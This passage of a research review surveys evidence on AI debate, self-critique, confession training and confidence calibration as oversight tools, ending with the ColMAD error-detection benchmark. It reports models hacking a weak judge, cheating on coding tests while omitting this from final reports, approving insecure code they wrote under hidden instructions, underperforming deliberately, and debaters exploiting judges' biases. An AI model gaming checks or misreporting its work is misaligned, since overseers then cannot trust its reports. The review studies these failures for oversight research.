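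| | Short critiques | Long critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors found | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False criticisms | 14 | 171 |
| Share of criticisms that are real | 30% | 5% |
| Time to check everything | 2 hours | 18 hours |
| Time per real error | 20 minutes | 2 hours |

The reviewer finds three more errors with the long critiques but spends 16 more hours checking them. That may be worthwhile for a bridge design, but few reviewers will keep checking carefully when 19 criticisms in 20 are false. If this reviewer loses patience and checks only a third of them, chosen at random, they will find about three errors in six hours, compared with six errors in two hours using the short critiques.

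False criticisms can also convince people. If the reviewer wrongly accepts one false criticism in 20, the short critiques lead to less than one such mistake, and the long ones lead to about nine. Requiring every debater to name a weakness in every debate could create the same problem, because debaters would have to give a criticism even when there is nothing to criticise.

### Whether models notice their own errors

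A model that misses its own mistake may lack the knowledge to see it, or may have the knowledge and fail to use it. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message asked what 1 + 1 is and stated that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and Tsui wrote the wrong answer into the model's own reply before letting the model continue. The "blind spot" compares how often the model still reached the right answer in each condition:

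blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. Fourteen open models had an average blind spot of 64.5% across trivial questions, school mathematics and harder mathematics. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the replies by comparing them with known answers.

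Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which shows that the models had the necessary knowledge. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time, and 86.8% with "Wait" added. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for a formal explanation of why producing an error makes a model less able to detect it.

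The 64.5% figure applies to models that answer without extended reasoning. Models trained to reason at length, as the strongest current ones are, had a small or even negative blind spot. Planted errors also exaggerate the problem. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could therefore have caught at least that share of these mistakes themselves, and they may not have known enough to recognize the rest.

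Nobody in these tests asked the model to look for a mistake. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did ask in *Self-Attribution Bias*, and still found a difference between a model's review of its own work and a fresh copy's review. They had ten models rate actions such as software patches and leaked emails. For some of the patches, tests showed whether the code worked, so the ratings could be checked against the test results.

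| When the model rated its own patch | Chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one |
|---|---|
| In a fresh conversation | 99% |
| In answer to a follow-up question | 92% |
| In the same reply as the patch | 89% |

The models mostly overrated the patches that failed, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch. In another test, the models had followed hidden instructions to write insecure code. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve that code when they reviewed it in the same conversation than in a fresh one. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias comes from reviewing the code in the conversation where it was written. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

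Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their patches least accurately when they gave the rating in the same reply as the patch. The study did not cover debate, but a debater usually writes its self-audit in the same reply as its argument, so the audit may be too mild even when the debater is not trying to hide anything.

### Criticising the criticism

If a critique is easier to check than the answer it concerns, a critique of that critique may be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. At the first level, a person answered alone. At the second, a person compared two earlier answers, wrote a critique and gave a final answer. At the third, a person did the same with two critiques.

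When people criticised other people's work, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% for the initial answers to 83% with critiques and 91% with critiques of those critiques. Much of the gain came from combining more people's effort. A vote among five separate answers would have reached 82%, and a vote among critiques that took about as much effort as the critique of critiques would have reached 87%. On the other four tasks, the critique of critiques beat a vote among critiques by less than three percentage points.

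Wen and colleagues then had people evaluate the work of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on questions where the models did better than the participants. The models also criticised their own answers and then their own critiques. The table gives the human judges' accuracy.

| What the person evaluated | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 72B | English, 7B | English, 72B | Average |
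|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: answered alone | 43.8 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 39.1 |
| AI answers | 53.1 | 68.8 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 62.1 |
| AI critiques of the answers | 56.3 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 64.5 |
| AI critiques of those critiques | 54.7 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding its self-criticism raised average accuracy by about two points, and the next level added nothing. One question is worth about 1.6 points in each column, so chance could easily explain the differences between the last three rows. Wen and colleagues are more optimistic and emphasise that the human judges usually did better than the AI output they were evaluating.

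The gains mostly disappeared when AI systems did all the work. On a set of hard questions with known answers, Qwen2.5-14B compared pairs of its own earlier answers. It reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. The figures for Gemma2 9B were 42.3% and 13.6%. A critic that shares the author's misunderstanding can do little to correct it, even with more levels of criticism.

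### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove a model's incentive to hide faults in its answers. The model answers and then, on request, writes a separate report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, the answer and the confession earn separate rewards, and the confession's reward depends only on its honesty, so admitting a fault cannot lower the reward for the answer.

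OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating on tests or breaking instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke the rules in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

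In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model using a weak AI judge to reward both its answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences of exact lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to hack the judge by putting "(12)" after a sentence to make it look as if it had 12 words. Yet its confessions became more honest during training, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

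In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by the effort each strategy takes. If a false confession has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, an honest one earns more reward on average when the judge can confirm it more than half the time, and a model that cheated deliberately can easily point to the evidence. An AI judge that compared confessions before and after training found that the trained model was more likely to state that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. Confessions appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, but most of those cases were borderline because the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not why.

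The main weakness of confession training for catching errors is that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. The training makes a model report information it already has, so it would help with a debater that is hiding Schedule 3 but not with one that has misread it.

A model that is not separately rewarded for honesty may not report a problem it knows about. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined coding agents whose tests conflicted with their instructions. Two AI judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in 454 of the 467 episodes in which it cheated, but models varied widely in what they then told the user. In a similar comparison of 44 model versions, *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that agents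 mentioned the faulty test in about 51% of final reports when they had cheated and 83% when they had not.

Models can also confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of these admissions may have been accurate, since a model can invent citations without being trained to. But a judge who treats every admission as true could mark down a sound argument.

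OpenAI's arrangement would need changes to work in a debate. If the judge reads the self-audit before deciding, an honest admission can make the debater lose, so the debater again has an incentive to name something harmless. But the self-audit can't help a judge who doesn't read it. One possible solution is to reward each debater based on the first judge's verdict, then show the self-audits to a second judge whose decision doesn't affect that reward. *Split Personality Training* (2026) goes further in separating the task from honest reporting on it, by putting the reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the main model works. None of this work tested confessions in a debate.

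### Whether an independent critic does better

A fresh copy of the model avoids the bias that comes from the conversation, but it shares the author's knowledge and habits. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared self-review, fresh-copy review and review by a different model. The 30 items reviewed were code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, and contained 150 planted errors in total. Software scored each review by matching its findings to the locations and descriptions of the planted errors.

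Self-review scored an F1 of 27.1% and review by a fresh copy scored 28.6%, a difference that was not significant. The score for GPT-5.4, a model from a different developer, did not differ significantly from the fresh copy's either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored lower than self-review, so a second model is useful only if it is capable enough.

The different models found partly different errors. Two reviews by fresh copies together caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by a fresh copy and one by a different model caught 56.7% (p = 0.006). However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer and not from variety. The reviews by the author's own model are less reliable as data, because the only records Song has of them are transcribed, and one run of doubtful origin had to be discarded.

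Khullar and colleagues found a clear benefit from a fresh conversation, and Song did not. One likely reason is that Song planted the errors, whereas Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged their own mistakes. The tasks also differed, since rating a patch requires only a number, while Song's reviewers had to find and describe each fault. Song's fresh copies also did not see the original request, which may have kept them from noticing some errors.

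Together, the experiments suggest that criticism works better from outside the conversation, and that a capable second model can find errors the first one misses. A debate opponent has both advantages if it is a different model, and it also has a reason to look for faults. An opponent that is a copy of the same model is more like a fresh copy reviewing the work, and it may share the author's misunderstandings, as Qwen's results on pairs of wrong answers suggest.

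None of these experiments tested a self-audit, because no critic had to keep defending the answer it was criticising. Chen and colleagues come closest by removing the self-audit from their collaborative protocol, which measures what the self-audit adds to that protocol's other rules. A more direct test would run the same debates with and without a required admission and record how often the losing side had named the flaw that made its answer wrong.

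## Measurements of how well stated confidence tracks correctness

In a self-audit, a debater names one weakness in its own argument but does not tell the judge how serious it is. The judge should be able to gauge that from a stated probability, provided that debaters who state 90% are right more often than debaters who state 60%. People have used these probabilities in three ways. A judge can use them to weigh one debater's argument against the other's, models that pool their answers can give the confident ones more influence, and a supervisor can use them to decide which cases need more review. A probability that is accurate enough for one use may be useless for another.

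### Discounting by the speaker's record

Probabilities are easiest to combine as odds, where 90% is 9 to 1. Suppose the manager with the warehouse lease puts the chance of an exit fee at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The critic then says it is 90% sure there is a fee. If the manager treats this as 9-to-1 evidence, the odds are multiplied by 9 and become 6 to 1, or about 86%.

Suppose the manager has the results of 100 earlier debates. The critic was right in 50 of them and stated 90% confidence in 40 of those. It was wrong in the other 50 and stated 90% in 30 of those. The critic is therefore only 1.33 times as likely to state 90% when it is right as when it is wrong. Multiplying the manager's starting odds of 2 to 3 (40%) by 1.33 gives odds of 8 to 9, or 47%, and the manager still accepts the free exit. If the other debater has the same record and also states 90%, the two statements cancel out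 and the manager is back at 40%.

With few past cases to count, a formula can fill the gaps. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, use this one to describe how people adjust an AI's stated confidence, and a judge could also adopt it as a rule:

log [v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log [c / (1 − c)]

Here c is the stated probability and v is the probability the listener adopts. The term b raises or lowers trust overall, and w sets how much weight the listener gives to differences in stated confidence. With b = 0 and w = 1, the listener accepts every stated probability unchanged. For the critic above, b = 0 and w = 0.13 turn 90% into 57%, which is how often it was right when it stated 90%, and turn 99% into 65%. Estimating b and w requires past cases with known answers, and a judge may have few of those for the kind of question that calls for a debate.

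### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues applied to human judges, works equally well for debaters:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is a stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a debater believes its answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and states 0.6, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it states 0.95 instead, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.36. In general, a debater that believes p and states q has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The debater can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p.

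The squaring is essential because, if the penalty were just the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, the same debater would expect a penalty of 0.48 for being honest and only 0.41 for stating 0.95.

A debater rewarded only for winning has no such reason to state its true confidence. If the judge accepts its answer 60% of the time when it states 0.6 and 80% of the time when it states 0.95, it should state 0.95 whatever it believes. Adding a Brier penalty to the reward for winning would reduce the exaggeration but not remove it. For a debater that believes 0.6 is right, stating 0.65 raises the expected penalty by only 0.0025, so even a slight gain in persuasiveness would outweigh it. Applying the penalty also requires knowing the right answer. Prover-estimator debate changes the incentive by rewarding the other side for correcting a wrong probability.

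The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which matter for different uses. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help anyone find its mistakes.

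### How well current models know when they are right

Outside debate, results vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact words from books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Lower scores are better, and guessing among the four options while stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing with 25% confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar spread among later models that answered questions as agents. In its most confident range, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98%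 confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time, while Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated.

Harder tasks produce larger errors. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis for which it estimated its chance of success at 50% or higher. After removing problems that were already solved or badly stated, they compared its forecasts with the results on 87 problems.

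| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts still helped to rank the problems by how likely the model was to solve them. The model was allowed to choose problems it was confident of solving, which probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because this selection favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. The model was also forecasting whether it would find a proof, whereas a debater states confidence in an answer it already has.

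Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. When the researchers asked for a percentage, stated confidence averaged 18 points higher for answers in the model's own reply. The gap ranged from under 2 points for one model to 35 for another. The researchers tested all four options for every question, so the models had not chosen these answers, and a debater assigned to a side could show the same bias. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the overconfidence without retraining. A debate protocol could do something similar by asking a fresh copy of the debater for the probability.

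### Debaters who both expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured models' confidence during competitive debates. Ten models debated six policy motions in three rounds and, after writing each speech, placed a bet from 0 to 100 on their chance of winning. Each row of the table covers 60 debates.

| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates ending with both sides above 75 |
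|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Two copies that see each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to 100. By the end of debates between different models, they added up to 167 on average. Hearing the other side made debaters more confident, and showing them each other's bets did not noticeably reduce their overconfidence. For comparison, Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters, who put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more from one debate to the next.

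Part of the rise may come from timing. Each model bet after writing its own speech but before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so its latest points were always unanswered when it bet. The models apparently did not allow for this, as a sensible debater would.

The debaters bet on whether they would win, and their bets can't be checked against correctness because the motions had no correct answer. The AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried also disagreed with one another and gave inconsistent verdicts on identical debates. The study therefore shows that debaters are overconfident on average, but not whether the more confident debater tends to have the better case. The second question matters more to a judge, who can correct for overconfidence if all debaters exaggerate equally.

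Bets rose less when Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to think about why they would win and also why the opponent could. In debates between copies, the average bet still started high, at 67.0, but rose only to 70.1, an increase of 3 points instead of 11. The instruction resembles a self-audit, though debaters did this thinking in private.

Three studies of consensus-seeking debate used questions with known answers, so they could compare confidence with correctness. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models answered difficult exam questions before any discussion and were right 75% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 99.5% for right answers and 97.2% for wrong ones. A judge could in principle use that difference, but it is smaller than the ordinary variation in confidence among the wrong answers.

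In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), discussion only slightly improved how well confidence tracked correctness. The AUROC rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second. Second-round confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness, but 0.69 with first-round confidence. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than those given with 60–70%. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where two models debated questions about cause and effect, neither model ever stated confidence below 60%. Models usually became more confident when they changed their answers, and did not become less confident when they kept them.

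### Confidence exchanged between models

Although these figures show that stated confidence tracks correctness poorly, models that pool their answers can benefit from sharing it. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini discuss questions with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each model gave its reasoning, answer and confidence, read the other's, and revised over two rounds. There was no judge, and the more confident model's final answer was used as the pair's answer. The models saw raw stated confidence in one version and calibrated confidence in another. Lin and Hooi calibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on a separate set of questions.

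The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| GPT-4o-mini's partner and the task | Better model alone | Discussion, no confidence | Raw stated confidence | Calibrated stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, long calculations | 62.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama, mixed reasoning | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama, exam questions | 82.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Llama, harder mathematics | 60.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
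| Phi-4, long calculations | 76.0 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Phi-4, mixed reasoning | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| Phi-4, exam questions | 78.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Phi-4, harder mathematics | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

Raw confidence added 2.4 percentage points on average, and calibrating it added another 1.2. But on long calculations, Phi-4 did better alone than in any of these discussions. The comparison also favours confidence in one respect, because Lin and Hooi picked an answer at random when two models without confidence figures still disagreed at the end. Still, the exchange itself seems to have helped, because the individual models' final answers also improved. For example, Llama's accuracy on mixed reasoning rose from 69.3% to 75.0% with calibrated confidence.

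Lin and Hooi also tested confidence computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer. When GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed on exam questions and one of them was right, the more confident model was the right one in 129 of 212 cases before discussion. After one round of discussion, it was right in only 27 of the 99 remaining cases, so trusting it would have been worse than tossing a coin. With Platt scaling, which calibrates confidence using similar questions with known answers, the more confident model was right in 263 of 394 cases before discussion and 100 of 174 after. Calibration matters here because two models may use the same scale differently. Questions with known answers are easy to get on a benchmark but much harder to get for the work that people most need help supervising.

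In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to state their confidence and to use that of others, rewarding them for right answers and for confidence that matched their accuracy. They also extended a mathematical model in which Choi and colleagues had shown that discussion leaves the average belief in the right answer unchanged. They proved that the average belief rises if confident answers are more often right than hesitant ones and agents give the confident answers more weight. Many of the measurements above cast doubt on the first of these conditions.

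Across six benchmarks, five copies of a model trained with a reward for calibrated confidence beat a plain vote among untrained copies by an average of 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that gain could come from the extra training, which used four of the six benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained other copies to combine answers without the confidence reward. When both versions began from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence training added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

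Attaching a confidence figure to each answer may not be enough to give discussion an advantage over working alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran small models in groups of ten copies, with each copy stating its confidence in every answer. Discussion was no more accurate than having each copy revise its own answer alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. They did not run the groups without confidence figures, so the result doesn't show whether the figures helped or harmed.

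### Deciding which cases need more review

Even badly inflated confidence figures can help reviewers choose which cases to check, provided they rank the cases usefully. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% were solved (24%), compared with five of the rest (7%). A mathematician with time to check only a few attempts would do better to start with those given high forecasts, though most of them are likely to fail.

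Several systems use confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from using confidence to weight the agents' claims. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, the measure was again the probability a model gave to its own words, not a figure it stated. Answers above 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, and those below 0.50 were right 50.9% of the time. Sending only doubtful answers to debate saves effort, but about one in seven answers above 0.99 will be wrong and skip the debate.

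Confident mistakes may need a critic most. *CRAwDAD* reports 577 cases in which debate corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. A supervisor who skipped debate above 90% confidence would have kept all 577 errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that AUROC for factual questions usually lies between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

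### How people read an AI's confidence

People usually have to infer an AI's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read only an AI's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. People overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. With ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (average AUROC of about 0.6). The models' internal probabilities distinguished them better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out information about how reliable the answers were.

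Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People rightly trusted answers less when the explanation began with "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. A debater could exploit both effects by writing long explanations that sound certain.

To estimate the effect of candid wording, the researchers kept only cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. There, people gave better-calibrated estimates and were better at picking out wrong answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to find a better answer once they doubted the AI's. In a debate, the opponent offers the judge an alternative, which might make a candid warning more useful.

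People can also learn to discount an AI's overstated confidence. Li and Steyvers had 200 people predict, in each of 50 trials, whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only clue. With an overconfident AI, people's predictions were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. When high confidence instead meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

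The conditions were unusually favourable because participants learned the right answer after every trial and could have been right 97% of the time by using the confidence figures perfectly. The debaters' figures described above are far less informative, and a judge deciding a hard question may not learn for months whether the verdict was right.

None of these studies provides direct evidence from debates before human judges for any use of debaters' stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues and Li and Steyvers tested people without a debate, and the experiments on exchanging confidence had no judge. The evidence from human judges is about their stated confidence in their own verdicts, and it is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges' confidence and accuracy both rose after debate, but confidence rose most after consultancy, where accuracy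 did not improve. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where debaters often exploited a known bias in human judgment, confident judges were no more accurate than the others, and the most confident were right less than half the time.

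## A benchmark test of quotation, self-criticism and confidence together

Most of the evidence on quotation, self-criticism and stated confidence comes from separate experiments. Chen and colleagues put all three rules into one protocol, Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate (ColMAD), and then removed them one after another. AI systems filled every role, including the judge's. People contributed only the expert labels that mark which answers contain errors.

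### How ColMAD works

The task is to decide whether a response written by some other AI model contains an error. ColMAD handles it in five steps:

1. Two models check the response separately, and each gives a verdict with its reasons.
2. If the verdicts match, that verdict is final and no debate takes place.
3. If they differ, each model defends its own verdict. In every round, each looks for points that the other has missed.
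4. Software compares the debaters' quotations with the original task and labels them verified or unverified.
5. An AI judge reads the exchange and decides. In the main tests, the judge was the same model as one of the debaters.

Before writing, a debater privately picks two to four checks that would settle the matter and applies them to both sides. The argument shown to the judge has a fixed form. The debater states a position, lists the checks with a pass or fail for each side, supports claims with quotes, and acknowledges the opponent's strongest correct point. The debater also includes a self-audit, a single short clause giving "one plausible failure mode in your argument". The argument ends with a verdict and a confidence figure between 0 and 1, briefly justified.

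In the lease dispute, the critic might list "does any fee apply in the third year?" as a check that the advice fails, and quote the opening line of Schedule 3. It might then admit that a later amendment could have removed the fee and state a confidence of 0.85.

The design limits what the three rules can contribute. The judge sees the whole task and the whole response, so a verified quote only points it to text it can already read. In the hidden-source experiments, by contrast, the judge could see the source only through quotes. The judge is told how to treat verified and unverified quotes but is told nothing about self-audits or confidence figures. The debaters are told that accurate calibration is one of the judge's priorities, but the judge's instructions do not include it.

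Step 2 saves money, but an error that both models miss never reaches a debate. If both had overlooked Schedule 3, ColMAD would have passed the advice without a debate. A correct response that both models wrongly flag also skips the debate.

### The errors in ReaLMistake

The main test used ReaLMistake, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024). They built it from mistakes that models had made on their own, whereas many earlier benchmarks used planted errors or artificial tasks such as sorting words. They wanted realistic tasks on which experts could agree whether a response was wrong, so they avoided ones like summarisation, where people differ over what counts as important. They collected 420 responses from GPT-4 and 480 from Llama 2 70B, an older open model.

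| Task | What the model had to do | GPT-4 responses with an error | Llama 2 responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | Write a word problem and its solution that meet a list of requirements | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Fact verification | Check every part of a claim against supplied passages | 62.9% | 80.6% |
| Answerability | Answer a factual question, or recognise that it contains a false statement or otherwise has no answer | 62.1% | 81.2% |

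The tasks produce different kinds of error. In GPT-4's mathematics problems, the most common error was breaking one of the requirements. In fact verification, it was misreporting the passages. On answerability questions, most errors involved wrong facts from the model's memory, and the task supplies no document to check them against. Exact quotation should therefore help most with fact verification and least with answerability.

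Fourteen university staff and graduate students labelled the responses, spending about six minutes on each, and a second person verified every label. Experts reached an average F1 of 95.7 on a sample of 210 responses, so the labels are fairly reliable.

In 2024, the strongest models were very reluctant to call a response wrong. On fact verification, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 caught only 12% of the errors in GPT-4's responses, although 95% of its flags were right. Kamoi and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes in wording could change recall substantially. Averaged over 12 models, recall was 17 points higher when the instructions asked a model to detect errors than when they asked whether the response was valid. Listing the "error" option first raised recall by 16 to 27 points. These changes affected the strongest models much less. Still, a method can raise recall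 by making a model more willing to flag errors, without making it better at telling good responses from bad ones.

### Scores against competitive debate and single models

Chen and colleagues score each method mainly by F2, which weights missed errors more heavily than false alarms. In their revised results, they repeated the tests with ten random seeds. ColMAD's average F2 was 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate's. On two pairs of evenly matched models, ColMAD also averaged 2.6 and 2.1 points higher than the stronger model working alone.

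An earlier version of the paper breaks down the results of ten such runs by task for one evenly matched pair, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives the mean F2 score on GPT-4's responses.

| Method | Mathematics problems | Fact verification | Answerability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 88.8 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 87.1 | 82.3 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
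| Vote, with random choice between differing verdicts | 88.6 | 81.2 | 68.4 | 79.4 |
| Competitive debate | 77.0 | 63.8 | 46.1 | 62.3 |
| ColMAD | 89.5 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 83.4 |

ColMAD's advantage over the better single model comes almost entirely from fact verification. Using GPT-4o-mini for mathematics and answerability and Llama for fact verification would give an average of 82.1, which is 1.3 points below ColMAD. The 95% confidence intervals for ColMAD and either single model do not overlap on average F2. However, those intervals show how much the score varies when the same models are run again on the same 420 responses, and do not include the uncertainty from having tested only those responses.

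Extra computing does not explain the difference either. A majority vote over 14 GPT-4o-mini answers, which used about as much text as a ColMAD debate, scored 82.0, compared with 86.3 for ColMAD in the same version of the results.

The results are less consistent when one debater is much better than the other. In the revised comparison, ColMAD was the only debate protocol that improved on the stronger single model on average across six pairs, but it only matched the stronger model on one of the uneven pairs. Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model on four of the six pairs. Consensus-seeking debate beat both single models when they were evenly matched, but not when their scores differed substantially. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model often gave up a correct verdict to reach agreement.

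The earlier version gives every pair's score from a single run with the models' randomness turned off. The first-named model in each pair also served as judge. DeepSeek-R1 is trained to reason at length, and Mistral-7B is much smaller than the other models.

| Debaters | Stronger model alone | Competitive debate | Consensus-seeking debate | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama | 82.2 | 57.3 | 75.4 | 86.3 |
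| Llama and GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 76.4 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral | 82.2 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Llama and Mistral | 81.7 | 74.2 | 62.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 71.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama and DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 84.7 |

These figures are provisional because the consensus-seeking score for the even pair is below those of both single models here but above them in the revised results. Chen and colleagues reported in the conference abstract that ColMAD outperformed earlier debate protocols by up to 10 percentage points. They removed that number from the revised abstract, which refers to consistent results over repeated runs.

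ColMAD did worse with two copies of the same model, and every debate method scored below a single model. When GPT-4o-mini debated itself and also judged, average F2 was 80.9 with ColMAD and 61.2 with competitive debate, against 82.2 for the model alone. With Mistral as the judge, the debate scores fell to 74.4 and 53.2. Two identical copies should rarely disagree, so the debaters were presumably assigned opposite sides. Chen and colleagues conclude that ColMAD depends on debaters that make different mistakes. They estimate that a judge who always sided with the correct debater would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task.

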